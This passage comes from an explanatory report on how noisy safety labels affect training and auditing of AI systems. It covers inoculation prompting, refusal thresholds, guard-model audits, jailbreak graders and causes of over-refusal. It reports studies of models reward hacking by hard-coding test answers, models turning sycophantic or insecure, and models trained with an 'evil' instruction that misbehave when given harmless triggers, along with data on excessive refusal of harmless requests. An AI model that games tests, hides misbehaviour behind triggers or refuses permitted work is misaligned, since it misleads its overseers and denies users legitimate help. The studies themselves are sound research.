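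A developer can ask raters separate factual questions, such as whether the robot touched someone, how fast it was moving and whether the person was hurt, and use a fixed rule to turn the answers into a harm label. If the definition of harm changes, the developer changes the rule and keeps the answers. Sun and colleagues use a list of 32 specific dangers, each with its own sequence of checks. Long lists need a second check because a single wrong "yes" is enough to produce a harm label, as with the 16 questions in DICES. The method also assumes that the questions cover the harm. A growing number of complaints about incidents in which every answer was "no" would show that a question is missing.

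### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer knows what kind of harm the labels miss but can't correct the labels. *Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what a language model learns from those errors. The developer tells the model in the training prompts to behave in the unwanted way, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. One example is the permission to cheat that prevented wider misbehaviour in the experiments described earlier.

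Two papers introduced the general method in October 2025. In one, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training, presumably because the cheating solutions still taught it to write valid code. The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

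Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, propose that the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising to the model, since training changes a model most when an example is improbable. If the model gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.1%, the usual loss is 6.9. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.7, so training should change the model's general behaviour much less. They also found that a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour did not protect the model, which supports this explanation.

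A developer can use the method without estimating s or f or knowing which labels are wrong. When Wichers and colleagues added the instructions to data without the bad behaviour, performance on the tasks did not fall significantly, although one model became worse at following other instructions. The method can also reduce *emergent misalignment*, the spread of misbehaviour to unrelated situations. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, it reduced the rate in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

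However, inoculation works only in systems that follow instructions, and it addresses only missed harm of a kind that the developer can describe in advance. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." made one instruction much less effective. They recommend choosing instructions that already bring out the behaviour strongly before training. Preliminary tests suggested that the protection may weaken as training goes on.

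A broad instruction may stop bad behaviour from spreading without removing the original fault. Tan and colleagues gave models the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training them on insecure code. The models became far less malicious in general but still wrote insecure code. Suppressing a fault may not teach the right behaviour either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim.

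Part of the apparent benefit may be unrelated to the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed training prompt can make what a model learns depend on that prompt, so good behaviour also fades when the prompt is absent. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next reduces this effect.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a small number of examples that are almost certainly clean. They give these examples ordinary prompts, repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training data, and add the inoculation instruction to everything else. In six tests, this preserved more of the wanted behaviour on average and let through less of the unwanted behaviour. Including bad examples in the clean set did substantial damage, but inoculating clean examples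 did little. A developer with unreliable labels should therefore admit a case to the clean set only when several sources agree that it is harmless, even if this excludes most of the harmless cases.

The most serious limit is that the unwanted behaviour may be hidden rather than removed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model later misbehaved under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the problem but did not remove it. In another experiment, models given the exact training instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on their own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

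A developer who doesn't know how many labels are wrong can't assume that a smaller share of wrong labels is safer. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave misaligned responses under the inoculation instruction 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% of the time after training only on bad examples. The rate was 15.7% after training on data that was 20% bad examples and 80% clean ones.

Anyone who types the instruction, or something like it, may bring the behaviour back. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type. In their main tests, typing the English instruction produced misaligned answers 12–32% of the time in models trained with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, and at most 8% of the time in models trained with the invented token. But the new version failed on flattery and harassment.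 Africa and Holmes also note that ordinary inoculation gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, although Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6. Inoculation is best treated as an addition to better labels.

### Whether to set a stricter limit

A developer who doesn't know s and f has to decide whether to apply a stricter limit just in case. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 have a true risk of 0.1%, 800 have a risk of 3% and 200 have a risk of 10%. The developer wants to refuse requests with a risk above 5% and must choose between a stated threshold of 5% and one of 2%, which was safe over the whole range in the sensitivity analysis.

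| | If s = 0.4 and f = 0 | If s = 0.8 and f = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5% | Answers the 200 riskiest requests, causing 20 harms | Works as intended |
| Threshold of 2% | Works as intended | Also refuses the 800 requests with a 3% risk, preventing 24 harms but refusing 776 harmless requests |

A 5% limit implies that one harm is as bad as 19 needless refusals. On that scale, the 20 harms in the top left cell are as bad as 380 refusals. Subtracting the 180 harmless requests that the chatbot was able to answer leaves a net loss of 200. In the bottom right cell, subtracting the 24 harms prevented, which count as 456 refusals, from the 776 refusals leaves a net loss of 320. The stricter threshold is therefore better only if the chance that the labels are the less sensitive kind is above 320/520, or 62%. The 5% limit already includes caution about harm, so uncertainty about the labels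 doesn't automatically justify more caution.

The best argument for the stricter threshold is that its mistakes are easier to find. Reviewers can read a sample of refused requests and relax the threshold if most are harmless, whereas finding missed harms takes a large audit. Starting strict therefore makes sense when the harm would be severe or permanent and the developer will actually review the refusals. The argument is weaker for a robot, because nobody learns what would have happened on a trip it didn't make.

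Needless refusals also cause harm, which can fall mainly on particular groups, as it did in Chehbouni and colleagues' experiment. A developer who chooses a stricter limit should therefore count refusals of harmless requests separately for each group and kind of request.

A stricter limit also does not help when the labels never record the harm from one action. It restricts the other actions first and may push the system towards the action whose harm is unrecorded.

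## Checking the trained system when the test labels may also be wrong

After correcting the labels or moving the limit, a developer still has to check whether the system now allows the intended level of harm. The usual test compares the system's predictions with labelled data held out from training. But the held-out labels came from the same sensors, raters or graders as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors that the test is supposed to find.

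### A good score with the wrong limit

Take the earlier chatbot, which receives 10,000 requests and should refuse any with a true risk above 5%. Suppose its labels catch 40% of harm and raise no false alarms, and its filter has learned those labels perfectly. A test with labels from the same source gives these results:

| Requests | Predicted risk | Harm rate in the test labels | True harm rate | Filter's decision | Correct decision |
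|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.1% | Answer | Answer |
| 800 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3% | Answer | Answer |
| 200 | 4% | 4% | 10% | Answer | Refuse |

The predictions match the test labels in every group, yet the filter answers 200 requests that it should refuse. A larger test set would only confirm the match more precisely. A developer who fixed the fault would also score worse on the test, because the corrected filter would predict a risk of 10% for the last group, two and a half times the rate in the test labels.

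Tests that measure only how well a system ranks cases have a similar weakness. The filter above ranks the three groups correctly, but its threshold may still be in the wrong place. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports a wide gap between ranking and labelling in models that judge whether a photographed situation is dangerous. In 600 pairs of scenes, Qwen3.5-2B gave the more dangerous scene the higher risk score 88.0% of the time, but it labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0% of pairs. Some gap is normal, since guessing would get 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second. In one pair, a user wanted to photograph trains. The model put the probability of danger at 8.5% when the user stood above the rail yard and 26.9% when the user stood on the track. Both were below its 50% threshold, so it called both scenes safe.

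Keeping training and test data separate doesn't reveal labelling errors that both share. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model, describes keeping each harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their translations in the same part of the data, so that the model couldn't score well by recognising a topic from training. But one written policy defined the labels in every part, so a mistake in the policy would affect both training and test labels.

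### Auditing the system's own behaviour

The check has to use fresh cases and labels from an independent source:

1. Freeze the trained system and its settings, then collect cases from its ordinary use or from realistic trials.
2. Keep the blocked cases as well as the allowed ones, and sample the two groups separately. For a blocked request, run the model without its filter in an isolated environment, so that reviewers can see the answer it would have given.
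3. Have people who didn't label the training data judge the cases blind, using the reference standard and weights described earlier for audits.
4. Report missed harm (the share of harmful cases the system allowed) separately from false blocking (the share of harmless cases it blocked).
5. Compare the true harm rate near the threshold with the intended limit.
6. Run the ordinary labelling process on the same cases and measure its s and f again.

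The fifth step matters because an average can hide the fault. In the table above, the chatbot answers every request and causes 53 harms in 10,000 answers, a rate of 0.53%. That is far below 5%, even though the chatbot breaks its limit on the riskiest requests.

With the running example's labels (s = 0.6 and f = 0.01), a filter set at 5% accepts true risks up to 6.8%. To detect this, reviewers could relabel requests that the filter scored just under 5%. If 68 of 1,000 are harmful, the 95% interval runs from about 5.3% to 8.5%, entirely above the 5% limit. If 27 of 400 are harmful, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 9.7%, so the filter might still be correct.

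False blocking also has to be judged against the limit. A filter with a 5% limit blocks many harmless requests even when it works as intended, since 94 of every 100 requests with a 6% risk are harmless. The filter is too strict if the true harm rate is clearly below 5% among requests it scored just above the threshold.

If the system was trained with a violation budget, the developer can compare the number of true violations with the budget. If it was trained with a fixed penalty, the developer can check how much true harm the system accepted for each unit of reward when choosing between a safer and a more rewarding action.

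Reviewers should judge the system by what it does, because its internal scores can be misleading. Barrios and Barrios had two models answer requests worded as a user would word them, with no safety instruction, and three other models judged whether each answer mentioned a risk. One of the two, LFM2.5-VL-3B, had ranked 92.7% of the pairs of scenes correctly, but it warned the user in 24.7% of the dangerous scenes and 26.0% of the safe ones.

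### Why an old audit may not transfer

Training changes the mix of cases on which an audit measured s and f, and a new model may write in a way that causes different grading errors. If a developer applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with old error rates, the corrected harm rate is wrong by

**[(1 − r) × change in f + r × change in s] / J,**

where r is the new true harm rate and J comes from the old audit. Suppose retraining halves true harm from 2% to 1%, but the new model's longer answers raise f from 1% to 1.5%. The reported rate is then 2.09%, and the old correction turns it into 1.84%, which hides most of the improvement.

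Comparing two models with one set of error rates can even reverse the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two language models graded the answers, and Fiedler estimated Gemma's lead in several ways:

| Method | Lead with Mistral Large as grader (95% interval) | Lead with Gemma 4 31B as grader (95% interval) |
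|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate human labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Reusing the error rates made a wrong result worse, and the intervals did not show the problem. The graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than Gemma's (0.09 and 0.18). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, and it overstated the lead.

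Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared correction. These checks can warn of a problem but can't prove that a correction is safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their J values did not clearly differ, but the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. Two models can also have the same J with very different s and f, as the two groups of patients did in the earlier healthcare example, so a developer should compare s and f directly.

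Refusal labels have the same problem. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. They detected refusals with a search for stock phrases and a small language model, then measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than ordinary ones. Three people read 500 of the responses labelled as refusals and found that 136 contained a real answer, often after a disclaimer. A set of rules that closely matched these readers' judgments classified 36.5% of all 218,901 labelled refusals as probably not refusals.

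Correcting these labels lowered the average difference only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points. But the difference for FANAR-1.9B fell from 20.5 points to 1.9, because the detector had misclassified that model's long, hedged replies as refusals. Label errors that change the average only slightly can therefore account for nearly all of one model's result.

The 36.5% figure is uncertain. The same rules flagged 27.6% of the 500 replies that people read. If those replies were a simple random sample, the gap is too large to be chance. The readers also saw only replies labelled as refusals, so they couldn't tell how many real refusals the detector had missed.

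### How far to trust public safety tests

Public tests come from outside the developer's own data, but their labels also contain errors. Tests of *jailbreaks*, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, usually rely on an automated grader to decide whether an attack produced a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such graders with 6,642 human labels, covering five kinds of attack on four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. Changing the score at which a grader labels an answer harmful wouldn't have helped much. One grader, tested on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

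These results don't mean that graders guess on ordinary traffic. The researchers asked people to label only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals and left the harder cases. The study therefore can't measure how much harm that first grader missed. According to the paper's counts, people judged 5,205 of the flagged answers harmless and 1,437 harmful, so about 78% of the flags were false alarms. (The paper attaches its percentages the wrong way round, but it also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.)

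False alarms also distort comparisons between attacks. One method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts and counts as successful if the grader flags any of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a safe model would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts. In one comparison, adjusting for false alarms moved Best-of-N from first place to last.

Adding more graders does not reliably fix this, because on some kinds of request the graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The researchers also offer a smaller test, limited to requests that graders judge more accurately, at 70% on average. It should give more consistent scores, but a developer who used only this test would learn little about the harms that graders find hard to judge.

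Even a test with correct labels can fail to measure whether a model recognises danger. Barrios and Barrios audited six tests of this ability. In the chat part of one test, MSSBench, a rule that classifies an image as unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, with 88.4%. The rule works because the safe images came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones came from the web. When the researchers selected 88 pairs with matching image sizes, the rule's accuracy fell to 50%.

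A test can contain a shortcut that models don't rely on. When Barrios and Barrios padded all the images to the same size, the two models that ranked the scenes best did almost as well as before. In another test, HoliSafe, both cases in a pair share one image. One model could rank these cases well from the text alone, so its score on that test is weak evidence of whether it understands pictures.

An auditor should always try a trivial rule first. *LogiScope-VQA* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on hazards in real warehouses. On questions about whether people were operating equipment properly, always giving the most common answer scored 80%. Only two models did better, with 81% and 82%, while a logistics expert scored 91%. A developer who saw only the 82% score might think the model was nearly ready to supervise a warehouse.

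### Who decides that a test label is wrong

When a system disagrees with a test label, the label may be wrong. The HaloGuard developers re-examined 1,420 of their guard's apparent errors on English prompts. They judged 77% of the apparent misses (prompts labeled harmful that the guard allowed) to be harmless. Counting those prompts as harmless lowered the smaller guard's rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of their examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men. Others depend on policy, such as a question in Spanish about how to "stalk" someone's Facebook photos, which the developers called safe because the photos are public.

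These decisions followed the developers' own policy, which they had also used to generate the training data. A guard that has learned a policy will look better when its mistakes are judged by that same policy. The 77% is therefore the share of these cases in which the developers' policy differed from the test labels, and an independent reviewer might reach a different figure.

The developers also re-examined only disagreements. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected results conservative, but the developers never reviewed the prompts that the guard allowed and the test labeled harmless, so any harmful ones among them weren't counted as misses. Suppose 1,000 test prompts are labeled harmful and 1,000 harmless, and the guard allows 95 of the first group and 957 of the second. If 77% of the 95 are really harmless, 22 misses remain among 927 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 2.4%. If 3% of the 957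 are really harmful, the 29 additional misses raise the rate to 5.3%. A fair correction needs a random sample of agreements as well as disagreements, and outside reviewers who don't know what the guard decided.

### When correct labels cause excessive refusal

A system that refuses too many harmless requests may have been trained on harmless examples labeled as harmful, but correct labels can have the same effect. Harmful and harmless requests often share most of their wording, so training a model to refuse harmful requests can also teach it to refuse harmless ones.

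Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, rewrote harmful training requests as harmless ones and measured how often models refused them. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before safety training. After training only on refusals, it refused all of them, perhaps because it had learned to refuse everything. A version also trained on general harmless requests still refused 71%, which fell to 45% when the requests were reworded to be less like the originals.

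Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that matched the harmful requests. Refusals fell from 57% to 21% on a set of ordinary questions and from 96% to 1% on school maths problems. However, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test. They counted refusals by searching for keywords, so these figures may include errors like those in the survey study.

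*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes rose together during safety training. Lu and colleagues then added an earlier stage that taught the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. After the same safety training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the look-alikes in one test, up from 34%, while its safety score barely changed (94% against 95%). Errors in the refusal examples can't explain that improvement, because both versions used the same examples. However, Lu and colleagues didn't audit the examples, so false alarms among them may have caused some of the remaining refusals.

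Language can mislead a model in the same way. An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not harmless ones, and it blocked a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty. The missing harmless translations caused this error, which could have happened even if every training label was correct. After the developers added harmless translations, the smaller guard still blocked 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, compared with 4.3% in its English tests.

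The following checks help to separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The test mistakes answers for refusals | Have people read samples of both labelled refusals and labelled answers from each model |
| The training labels contain false alarms | Relabel the training cases most similar to the refused requests, without showing reviewers the old labels |
| The labels are right, but similar harmless examples are missing | Count harmless and harmful training cases with the same topic, wording or language |
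| The limit is deliberately strict | Measure the true harm rate among requests refused near the threshold |

Several causes may be present at once, so a developer can measure their effects by retraining small copies of the system, changing one thing at a time. One copy gets corrected labels, another keeps the old labels but gets matched harmless examples, and a third gets the same number of unrelated harmless examples as a control. If only the corrected labels reduce refusals, false alarms are the likely cause. If the matched examples help much more than the unrelated ones, the main problem is probably that harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Each copy also needs testing on harmful requests, since a copy that refuses fewer harmless requests may also refuse fewer harmful ones.
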